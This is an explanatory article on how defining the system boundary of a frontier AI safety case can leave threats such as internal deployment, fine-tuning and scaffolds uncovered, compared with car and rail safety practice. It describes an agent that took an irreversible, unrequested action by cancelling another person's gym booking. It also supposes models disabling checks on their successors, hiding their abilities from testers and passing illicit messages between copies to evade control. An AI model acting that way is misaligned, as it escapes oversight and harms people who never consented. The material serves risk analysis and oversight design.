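# How the choice of system boundary leaves threats outside a frontier AI safety case

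## What a safety case covers and how its system is defined

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear, rail and petrochemical industries have used safety cases for decades, and their regulators may have to approve one before licensing a facility. Some AI companies and governments have since taken up the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because a safety case is about a particular system, the way a developer defines that system determines which dangers the case has to address.

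The UK was the first country to introduce safety cases formally, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases. Until then, assurance mostly meant following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether this works better than design rules. They report that most practitioners think well of the method, while some critics say it produces false assurance.

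The developer normally writes the safety case. A reviewer, who may work for the developer or for an outside body, looks for faults in it, and the case then goes to the decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator. Outside review matters because developers have reasons to judge their own work leniently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with the company.

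AI companies have only begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores) continues. OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's plan for four outside groups to assess models during training and internal use, as a complement to safety cases.

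A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a company's standing policy for managing risk across all its frontier systems. A developer can base a case on its framework, for instance by arguing that a new model stays below the framework's capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also argue that a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

### The four parts

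Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. An invented developer, Aldermoor, will serve as an example. Aldermoor has trained a model named Alder and sells access to it through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model while it stays on Aldermoor's computers. Aldermoor's own engineers use Alder to write code. The company also sells fine-tuning, in which customers train Alder further on their own examples. Next year it will release a smaller version, Alder Mini, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

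The objectives define "safe enough". Aldermoor might borrow an illustrative threshold from Buhl and colleagues and aim to show that Alder's annual chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Early AI safety cases may have to use a proxy instead, such as a level of hacking skill that the model must not reach.

Arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. One of Aldermoor's claims is that Alder cannot break into a well-defended computer network. Evidence supports the claims, and can include test results, reports from specialists hired to attack the system, and forecasts of how much better the model might get with new tools. A reviewer has to check the logic as well as the evidence, because the claims may all be true and still not imply the objective.

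Aldermoor is making an inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. In 2024 AISI, the British government body now called the AI Security Institute, thought arguments from capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the time, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For more capable systems, a developer can turn to a control argument (safeguards prevent the harm), a trustworthiness argument (the system reliably does not cause harm even though it could) or a deference argument (other AI systems have verified that it will not cause harm). Developers may soon have to make that change, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable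 for the most capable systems.

### What the scope should state

The scope is the full set of conditions under which a safety case claims to hold. Part of it is the system boundary, the line between what the case assesses and what it treats as the surroundings. Buhl and colleagues ask for three things, which Aldermoor could supply as follows:

- A detailed specification of the system and its intended setting, including its training, its safeguards and the way people reach it. Aldermoor specifies Alder 1.0, behind a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, for anyone who opens an API account.
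- The changes to the system or the setting that the case already covers, and the changes that require an updated case. Aldermoor might cover small edits to Alder's standing instructions and require a new case before it releases any weights. It can also leave a margin for expected improvements.
- Any other limits, in particular the period, the assumptions and the excluded uses. Aldermoor's case lasts one year, assumes that trick prompts do not defeat the filter, and excludes medical diagnosis.

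People can still ask Alder for a diagnosis even if the safety case excludes that use. Buhl and colleagues note that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses. Barrett and colleagues would have the developer distinguish between what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is explicitly out of scope. The environment category is useful because a safety argument often relies on things it does not assess, such as the customer's network or the law.

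OpenAI said its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case that followed only these guidelines would therefore contain no argument about the finished product.

A complete scope is hard to write for frontier AI because developers release these systems to very large numbers of people for open-ended use, so nobody can assess every scenario individually. Buhl and colleagues think developers may have to write cases for specific applications as capabilities grow. But they also see a commercial and a public interest in keeping the scope broad, since a broader case permits more beneficial uses.

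### A model, a product and a company

People use "Alder" to mean at least three systems. One is the model, a trained network that turns an input into an output. Another is the API product, which adds the filter, standing instructions, account checks and logs. The largest is Aldermoor's whole use of Alder, including its engineers, code, computing infrastructure and human supervisors. Each system has its own hazards and safeguards, so evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, testing the model alone does not measure the filter, and the filter's test results are irrelevant to engineers who work without it.

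Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call the assurance boundary "relative" because the system under assessment may be a model alone or an agent that includes its own software and guardrails, and that agent can in turn become a component of something larger. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws a much wider boundary, around the whole of a generic AI company, on the grounds that the risk of losing control of an AI system is especially acute where the system can write to the developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the pipelines that train and test it.

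Barrett and colleagues worked through a product-level case for a fictional robotics firm, RobotCorp, which wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. They drew the boundary around the model as RobotCorp has configured it, its surrounding software and permissions, the monitoring of the code it produces, and measures that limit the damage if harmful code gets through. The base model as Google supplies it belongs to the environment. RobotCorp relies on it but does not assess it.

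Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published safety case as a ready-made component, but it fitted badly. DeepMind had argued about deployment inside Google, where it could assume Google's own oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. The case also set its threshold at "severe harm", which they took to mean losses of more than $1 billion, far more than many customers would tolerate. Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument, because it relied on the oversight around the model.

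The external reviewers of the same case had trouble identifying its boundary. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. These terms could describe either a coding assistant in one research team or an agent with access to Android, Chrome and Search, which pose very different risks.

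The technology itself makes it harder to define the system in an AI safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that aviation and nuclear engineers could rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs, while an AI system's risks change with fine-tuning, added software and the setting in which it is used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little practical advice on where to draw the boundary of a system that combines parts from several suppliers.

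### Five choices about the boundary

Suppose Aldermoor's first safety case covers Alder 1.0 behind its filter, as API customers use it. Five further choices determine how much else the case covers. Here, a threat is a path by which an AI system could contribute to serious harm, through misuse or its own behaviour. A coverage gap is a threat that no argument in the case addresses.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for practical work such as coding or research. Aldermoor's engineers use Alder without the customer filter and let it edit the company's code. Alder could plant a weakness in that code, or disable a check in the software that will train its successor. If the system boundary includes only the API product, the safety case doesn't cover this threat. Alder's poor hacking results give little reassurance, because Aldermoor tested whether it could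 break into a network from outside, and a coding agent already has permission to be inside. The reviewers of DeepMind's case illustrate the point with an accident in July 2024, when privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls were enough for a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike to crash 8.5 million Windows systems.

Companies treat internal use as something they can include or leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Internal use can reveal novel failures that pre-deployment evaluations did not capture, as happened during limited internal use of a long-running model described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access and built new evaluations based on what it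 had seen.

Fine-tuning access lets people outside the developer train a model further, through a hosted service or on its weights. One of Aldermoor's customers might upload a large collection of working attack programs and train Alder on them until it can write attacks that the tested version could not. Aldermoor can include this threat in the case by listing customer fine-tuning as a covered change, but then it needs evidence about models that customers have trained, including malicious customers. It could instead require a separate case before it opens the fine-tuning service. If the scope doesn't mention fine-tuning, readers may assume that the tests of Alder 1.0 apply to every customer's variant.

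Customers also build scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. A customer who runs a hundred copies of Alder with a shared notebook and a command line might complete an intrusion that Alder failed when Aldermoor tested it with one attempt and no tools. The safety case covers this threat only if Aldermoor tests Alder with scaffolds about as good as those its customers can build, or restricts what they may build. Harm can also occur without a hostile customer. Lu and Bengio describe an incident, reported by ABC News, in which an Australian user asked an agent running Anthropic's model Claude in the agent software OpenClaw whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of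 the queue. The user had not asked for this, and the agent could not undo it.

When Aldermoor releases Alder Mini's weights, it gives up the controls its API provides. Others can then make open-weight derivatives, which are altered versions of a model whose weights can be downloaded. Someone could train Alder Mini to stop refusing dangerous requests and run the result on a private computer, where Aldermoor has no filter, no logs and no account to close. With its hosted fine-tuning service, Aldermoor can still inspect the training data and turn a customer away. A safety case that covers Alder Mini only as released excludes its derivatives. To include them, Aldermoor would have to argue that the model stays harmless after determined outsiders have modified it.

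Later versions raise the same issue even when no outsider is involved. Four months after launch, Aldermoor replaces Alder 1.0 with Alder 1.1 behind the same API. The new version is better at ordinary programming and, as a side effect, at finding security flaws. If the case covers "Alder" without a version number, a reader could take last spring's tests as evidence about a model that did not exist when Aldermoor ran them. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can update a model without telling the firms that build on it, so customers may not know about the change. Barrett and colleagues included a rule for this in RobotCorp's case. The case's claim is valid for three months, and if RobotCorp moves from Gemini 2.5 to a later model, the coding agent can no longer merge code until the firm has validated the new configuration.

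## How a narrow boundary leaves a threat without an argument

A safety case can be right about everything it covers and still leave a serious threat unaddressed. Even a flawless argument about Alder's API customers gives no reason to think the engineers' unfiltered copy is safe. Aldermoor's board could mistake the conclusion for one about Alder in general and approve more than the case supports.

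### Four routes to a coverage gap

A threat can end up without an argument in four ways. The developer may exclude it by definition, cover it with an assumption that nobody tests, leave it at an interface where each side expects the other to deal with it, or change the system until the safety case no longer describes it. The grouping is this reference's own, and more than one of these can apply to the same threat.

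If Aldermoor defines deployment as access by customers, its engineers' use of Alder does not count as deployment, and nobody has to argue that it is safe. Laws can have the same effect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a legal definition of deployment may leave out internal systems even where no research exemption applies. A definition of harm can exclude threats too. If Aldermoor counts only events with 1,000 or more deaths, its case need not address an intrusion that closes a hospital for a week. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether giving a system the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide.

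A safety case's top-level claim is sometimes broader than its intended scope. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the external reviewers found DeepMind's top-level claim very broad, though the case seemed meant to cover only severe harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the case also covered people misusing such a model, or harm from ordinary mistakes.

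An untested assumption is harder to spot than an omitted threat, because the safety case does mention the threat. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of claims a developer might rely on: outsiders cannot steal the model's weights, and companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Aldermoor could test the first claim by hiring specialists to attempt a theft. The second is a prediction about strangers, some of whom may have signed up in order to break the terms. If Aldermoor states the second claim without supporting it, its safety case will mention the threat from malicious customers but contain no argument about it.

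An interface gap arises when two parties each rely on the other to address a threat. Suppose Aldermoor relies on its customers to limit what Alder may do on their networks, while one customer, a hospital software firm, relies on Aldermoor to have trained Alder to refuse destructive commands. Both firms could pass their own reviews even though nobody has shown that Alder will not delete patient records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers have no standard way to list dependencies, or responsibilities at interfaces, when they set a scope. Frontier AI also blurs the roles that older standards rely on, since a customer who fine-tunes a model is partly its producer. Much simpler interfaces have failed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial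 units and NASA's expected metric ones.

The last way a threat can end up without an argument is through changes after testing. Aldermoor can make its safety case obsolete without touching the model, for instance by giving Alder a web browser in June when all the tests date from March. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists tools, permissions and operating environments among the things that move the boundary of frontier AI. The users change too, and Clymer and colleagues note that customers may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than the evaluators did. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to keep measuring after launch, for example how often a model refuses harmful requests in practice.

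These gaps need different fixes. More testing helps when the gap is an assumption, but not when the definitions exclude the threat. Two firms can also each test thoroughly without discovering that neither is responsible for a problem that falls between them.

### A correct case that misses most of the risk

Suppose Aldermoor will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that Alder causes a catastrophe. The numbers below are invented.

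| Path to catastrophe | Chance per year | Does the case cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| API product as sold | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Aldermoor's internal use | 1.5 in 10,000 | No |
| Copies that customers have fine-tuned | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Interfaces with customers' systems | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| All paths together | About 4 in 10,000 | |

The safety case correctly reports a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 from inside the boundary, which is half the limit. The total risk is about four times the limit, and seven-eighths of it comes from outside the boundary.

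Adding the figures slightly overstates the total, because two catastrophes could happen in the same year. If the paths are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9994 in 10,000. It would be lower if the paths tended to fail together, but it cannot be lower than the largest single figure, 1.5 in 10,000, which is already over Aldermoor's limit.

The boundary also affects where Aldermoor spends its effort. The company could work for a year to halve the risk from the API product and lower the total only from 4 to 3.75. Removing that risk entirely would lower it to 3.5. Halving the risk from internal use would lower the total further, to 3.25, but a manager who sees only the safety case has no way to know that.

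A real developer would not have this table, because it would have little reason to estimate the paths it had excluded, and nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe to a fraction of 1 in 10,000. Aldermoor has the burden of proof, and its safety case gives no reason to believe that the excluded paths are negligible, though they might be.

### A bound that depends on an assumption

A threat inside the boundary can cause a similar error. Suppose the API case really does establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, provided that trick prompts do not defeat Alder's filter. Aldermoor is 90% confident of this. If the filter does fail, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The total is then:

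(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109

This is almost 11 in 10,000, or about 11 times the stated bound. More than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, which the case did not examine.

The calculation uses a formula from Ord and colleagues, who were writing about asteroids and particle colliders:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

An expert who puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated the risk only for the case where the safety argument has no critical flaw. Ord and colleagues suppose that an argument that looks solid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning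 to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that the upper bound on its risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the same scrutiny as leading ones. Retraction rates are a poor guide to whether an AI filter will hold, because attackers search for weaknesses to exploit in a filter but not in a medical paper. Aldermoor should get its own figure by attacking the filter.

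Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed argument for a very small risk estimate is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any alternative value is higher. They accept that in general a flaw could as easily do either. Their point about small estimates applies to Aldermoor. If its bound of 1 in 10,000 is too pessimistic, the true risk is lower by at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a broken filter would raise the risk by a hundred times that amount.

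Another objection is that every argument might be wrong, so the problem is hopeless. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument shrinks the doubt without removing it. Aldermoor has two ways to do something similar:

- It can test the filter until it is 99% confident, which brings the total down to about 2 in 10,000.
- It can add staff who review suspicious accounts. If they prevent nine out of ten of the catastrophes that a broken filter would allow, the total falls to 1.9 in 10,000, even at the original 90% confidence.

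The reviewers help only if they catch attacks that the filter misses. A prompt that disguises an attack as homework might fool both.

Choosing a system boundary means assuming that whatever lies outside it matters little. Ord and colleagues count such choices among the possible errors in a model. For example, an astronomer predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth has to decide whether to include the other planets and the Sun. If the astronomer leaves out a body whose pull matters, the prediction can be wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect.

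### Cases that pass separately and fail together

Aldermoor could respond by writing more safety cases. Suppose it writes five, for the API product, internal use, the fine-tuning service, customers' scaffolds and Alder Mini, and holds each to the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the estimated risk is 0.8 in 10,000 for each, all five pass without any reviewer making a mistake, but together they allow a risk of about 4 in 10,000.

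Aldermoor's error is using the whole limit in each of the five cases. It should divide the limit among them, either in equal shares of 0.2 in 10,000 or with larger shares for the activities it values most. Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) says in its safety guidance that a project's criteria for tolerable risk should make it possible to assess the aggregated risk of the whole system.

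HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns its inspectors about three partial views of risk: considering hazards in isolation, looking only at a slice of time, and assessing each location separately when the risk belongs to the whole system. The five cases consider hazards in isolation. Aldermoor would be looking only at slices of time if it applied the limit separately to each version of Alder. Three versions a year, each with a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 over its four months of service, add up to an annual risk of 2.4 in 10,000.

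Comparing each version with the one before can hide an even larger increase. Frontier developers often assess "marginal risk", the extra risk relative to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can let the absolute risk rise gradually without being noticed. If Aldermoor allows each version to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten updates will be about 2.6 times its starting level.

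A measure that improves one case can worsen another. HSE gives the example of an extractor fan that protects workers by blowing fumes out towards the public. It expects the employer to weigh the added risk to the public against the benefit to the workers. If Aldermoor tightens its API filter and the most determined attackers switch to running Alder Mini on their own computers, the API case improves by more than overall safety does.

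Even a careful sum leaves out threats that depend on two parts of the system together. Alder, working as an internal coding assistant, might write a subtle flaw into the customer filter, which an outsider later exploits. The internal case covers only damage inside Aldermoor, and the API case takes the filter's code as given.

### Starting from the whole deployment

Clymer and colleagues designed a method that works in the opposite direction. The developer begins with everything it wants to deploy and cuts it into smaller parts only later. They call the whole collection an "AI macrosystem", made up of AI models, other software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for restricting use if something goes wrong. The method has six steps:

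1. Define the macrosystem and the decision. Aldermoor lists every use of Alder, together with the filter, the logs and the people who supervise it, and states exactly what it wants permission to do.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes. "Alder will not cause a catastrophe" is too abstract to test, so Aldermoor replaces it with claims such as "Alder will not copy its weights off our servers".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting. These are claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as the company's ability to keep human thieves out.
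4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse. One copy of Alder and the program that monitors it could form a subsystem.
5. Assess each subsystem alone, by asking how it could bring about an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others.
6. Assess the interactions, by asking what the subsystems could bring about together.

Assessing each subsystem separately takes some care when there are millions of them, because small risks add up. If each of *n* subsystems has an independent chance *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million copies with a one-in-a-billion chance each, that is about 1 in 1,000.

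Clymer and colleagues reject this formula as a model of the real risk, partly because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose Aldermoor will shut down every copy of Alder as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before Aldermoor catches any. If attempts are independent, the chance of that, once attempts begin, is the probability that an attempt succeeds divided by the probability that it either succeeds or is caught. With a 2% chance of success and a 38% chance of capture, this is 2/40, or 5%. Aldermoor multiplies this by the chance that any copy makes a competent attempt. But attempts are not independent, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the system practice attempts before testers measure its success rate.

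Interactions are harder to assess, and separate narrow cases leave them out. Many copies might attack at the same moment, before staff can respond, or pool their knowledge to design a weapon that no single copy could. A jailbreak might spread from one copy to the next. Clymer and colleagues admit that it would be difficult to test this by training a thousand AI systems to take over a mock company. They propose measuring how the quality of dangerous research rises as the number of copies grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, though the copies might hide their abilities. They also propose estimating how many illicit messages could pass between copies before the developer noticed.

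The method closes several gaps in Aldermoor's first case. It treats internal use as deployment, and it attributes to the macrosystem any catastrophe caused by AI systems that "originate from" it, which would include a stolen copy. But it covers only the deployment window, a set period after which the developer needs a new assessment. Clymer and colleagues illustrated the method with a hypothetical case, which shows how a developer could search for interactions but gives little evidence that the search would succeed.

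Their account of safety arguments also helps explain why boundaries are becoming more important. A full inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers and after the model has been fine-tuned to cause harm. If Aldermoor could establish that for Alder, the company's choice of boundary would matter much less, because the same evidence would cover engineers, fine-tuning customers and most scaffolds. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers will find the best scaffold for any given task, so testers must argue that they came close enough. A control argument holds only where its safeguards are in place, so as models become too capable for inability arguments, the same narrow boundary leaves more threats outside.

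### The dispute over how wide a case should be

Buhl and colleagues think narrower cases may become necessary, but they allow that better assessment and safeguards may keep broad cases feasible. Safety engineers push hardest for wider cases.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a case for the whole system in its social setting. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument about a model supports an argument about the larger system that contains it, which supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. Habli and colleagues point out that a model does not produce harm by itself. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon becomes dangerous when a novice has hostile intentions and the resources to use its advice, so a claim about this capability is partly a claim about society.

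A system trained to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the value of a wide view. Abrupt changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. The system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while doctors had made them in 3% of the same cases. After its developers added a penalty for such changes and gave the system information about the relative change in dose, its figure fell to 8%. The developers had to know what was dangerous on the ward before they could measure it in the model. The comparison with frontier AI is limited, though, because a sepsis system has one task and doctors can list most of its hazards.

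Habli and colleagues would allow a single safety case to contain separate arguments, such as those for the airborne and ground-based parts of a navigation system in an aviation case. They concede that a narrow focus can give stronger and more detailed evidence, and they accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, need assurance whatever the context.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is more concerned with narrowness in time. It objects that much of the work on frontier AI assesses only whether a finished model is safe to deploy, when a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until its retirement. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they were tested without crashing. It also criticises a proposal to write a separate "pretraining safety case" (pretraining is the first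 and largest stage of a model's training), arguing that the stages of development are too interrelated to split. Habli co-wrote both this paper and the BIG proposal, so they are not independent support for a wide scope.

The objection to splitting should not rule out every case about a single stage. Aldermoor has to decide whether to begin training before it has a product to assess, and a case limited to training would help it decide. The harm comes later, if the company treats the training case as final and never checks whether its assumptions still hold for the product.

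*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies may exploit legal categories to reduce their regulatory burden. A developer that draws its own system boundary has the same temptation, which is a good reason to let an outside reviewer challenge the boundary as well as the argument inside it. The paper does not propose a solution to the boundary problem.

On balance, narrow cases are better for producing evidence, and whole-system cases for finding what that evidence misses. A developer could write narrow cases, then use an overall case to add up their risks and check for interactions. It is unclear whether anyone can yet write that overall case for a general-purpose model with millions of users. Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Habli and colleagues present a completed one for a real frontier system, and the latter urgently call for case studies. The reviewers of DeepMind's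 case found that a broad claim nobody can test is no improvement on a narrow one.

### When a narrow scope is sound

A narrow scope is sound if the developer declares it and enforces it, and if somebody owns the threats that remain outside.

A developer should name each exclusion and give a reason for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* does this for its own subject matter. It leaves out military uses, acknowledges that they bring serious risks, and explains that its research focus is elsewhere. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for justifying and documenting its exclusions, because the framework offered no reason for omitting risks such as persuasion and automated AI research. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend also establishing which portion of the "risk universe" a case is meant to cover and how it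 fits with other cases.

Enforcing an exclusion means keeping the excluded activity rare. If Aldermoor's case excludes internal use, its engineers should be unable to open Alder without separate approval. This barrier need not be perfect, and it would probably achieve far more than a sentence in the terms of service. If it stops 95% of internal use and the risk falls in proportion, the original 1.5 in 10,000 drops to 0.075 in 10,000, which Aldermoor can add to its total.

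The owner of a threat must be able to act on it. In safety engineering, a risk owner or duty holder decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. HSE expects duty holders to deal only with risks that they can control or whose consequences they can mitigate. A hospital software firm can own the risk from the permissions Alder has on its network, but not the risk from how Aldermoor trained the model. Formal contracts between safety cases can record who has promised what. Somebody must also own the total risk, or Aldermoor will again have five safety cases that each pass with nobody responsible for the whole.

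An API-only case for Alder could meet all of these conditions, but a case for Alder Mini that covers only the model as released could not. Aldermoor can declare that the case excludes altered copies, but once the weights are public it cannot stop anyone from making them, and the people who make the dangerous ones will not accept responsibility for the risk. Aldermoor therefore has to make its argument about altered copies before it releases the weights.

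## How safety engineering draws boundaries and manages interfaces

No single company builds every part of a car or a railway, so engineers have long had to argue for the safety of parts that somebody else will assemble. Aldermoor has the same problem when it sells Alder to a firm that will connect it to tools Aldermoor has never seen. The car and railway industries deal with this mainly by writing down what each part needs from its surroundings and making somebody responsible for checking that those needs are met.

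### Defining the item before looking for hazards

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its unit of assessment is the "item". *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) describes an item as at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator that together carry out a function of the whole vehicle. Automatic braking is an item, and the radar that feeds it is only one part of that item.

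Engineers begin with an item definition, which describes the item and everything it depends on or interacts with. They collect its purpose, operating modes, applicable laws, operating conditions, interfaces and known hazards. The concept-phase part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) places the hazard analysis after this definition, so an omission in the definition carries into the analysis. If nobody lists the trailer connection as an interface, for example, nothing prompts the analysts to ask what a faulty trailer could do to the brakes.

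For each hazardous event, the engineers then write a safety goal and rate how strictly they must meet it. The rating depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether people could control it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), an earlier guideline to the standard, uses an airbag as an example. The hazard is that the airbag inflates for no reason, and the goal is that it inflates only in a crash that calls for it. The designers can fit two independent accelerometers facing different ways and two firing circuits, so that the airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

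The boundary is less obvious when a function extends beyond the car. Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners' *Traffic Optimization for Signalized* (2020) applied ISO 26262 to vehicles that coordinate with traffic signals. The group had to identify the system's boundary and intended functions before setting safety goals, because a fault at the roadside might matter as much as one in the car.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions but leaves out how well a system performs when it works as designed. A camera that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual costume, for instance, may have no fault. A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards from inadequate specifications and inadequate performance (ISO, 2022). Cyberattacks come under a third, ISO/SAE 21434, which starts from a separate item definition with its own boundary and assumptions, according to *Item Definition*, from the glossary of the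 software vendor itemis. Most of the threats in Aldermoor's safety case would fall under ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 rather than ISO 26262. For example, Alder could write a working attack program for a criminal without malfunctioning.

### Parts built for an unknown host

A chip supplier may not know which car its chip will go into. ISO 26262 allows the supplier to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", a part assessed on stated assumptions about the vehicle that will use it. The supplier assumes what a real vehicle project would have specified, such as the safety requirements the chip must meet and the equipment around it, and then develops the chip to the standard. Whoever builds the chip into a vehicle has to compare those assumptions with the real design.

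The supplier's safety argument depends on conditions called assumptions of use. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a document from the chip maker Microchip, defines them as assumptions about the conditions in which a customer uses the component, and requires every one to be verified. For example, a supplier might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power if the voltage rises too high. If the car maker leaves that circuit out, the safety argument no longer applies, even though the chip is unchanged.

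*Safety Element out of Context* (2012) names the distribution of safety activities along the supply chain as one of the challenges of applying ISO 26262. Šljivo and colleagues add that the standard lists the information companies must exchange but gives little guidance on how to reuse a part together with its evidence. A late signal might be dangerous in one machine and harmless in another, so the supplier cannot say in advance which of its test results will matter.

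Šljivo and colleagues give each component a formal contract, which guarantees certain behaviour if the component's surroundings meet stated assumptions. Strong contracts hold in every setting, while weak contracts hold only in some and let a supplier offer extra guarantees to customers who accept extra conditions. They tried the method on software that moves a lifting arm to a preset position. They developed the software once and reused it in two construction machines.

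When an assumption turns out to be false, they say the builder can redesign the system around the component, add a wrapper that converts the component's inputs and outputs, modify the component or replace it. They also warn about assumptions that one party forgot to write down. For instance, one component's timing guarantee may depend on a particular compiler setting, while the contract for a related component doesn't mention the compiler.

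### How rail passes conditions upward

Railway signalling engineers arrange safety cases in levels. Their European standard is EN 50129, and BSI's *Railway Application* (2026) is the British version of the edition approved in April 2026. A generic product case covers a device, such as an axle counter, which counts wheels to detect whether a train has left a stretch of track. A generic application case covers a class of uses for these devices, such as signalling on single-track lines. A specific application case covers one real installation.

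The generic levels save work because a national railway can accept a product approval from another country without repeating the assessment. According to BSI, this mutual acceptance applies only to generic products and applications, not to specific ones. A template from the Irish rail regulator, CRR, similarly allows a project to submit generic cases in support, but only the specific case can lead to acceptance.

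Safety-related application conditions connect the levels. These are the assumptions of use on which a lower-level safety case depends. The case above it must either show that each condition is met or list it among its own conditions. Suppose the axle counter's case requires staff to confirm that the track is empty after anyone resets the device. The case for single-track signalling cannot identify those staff, so the condition passes to the case for a particular line, which must name the procedure and the people who will follow it. If nobody can meet a condition, the project stops at this last stage, before trains run.

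Aldermoor's terms of service also contain conditions, such as a ban on connecting Alder to industrial machinery. Unlike rail conditions, these do not require customers to show anyone how they comply.

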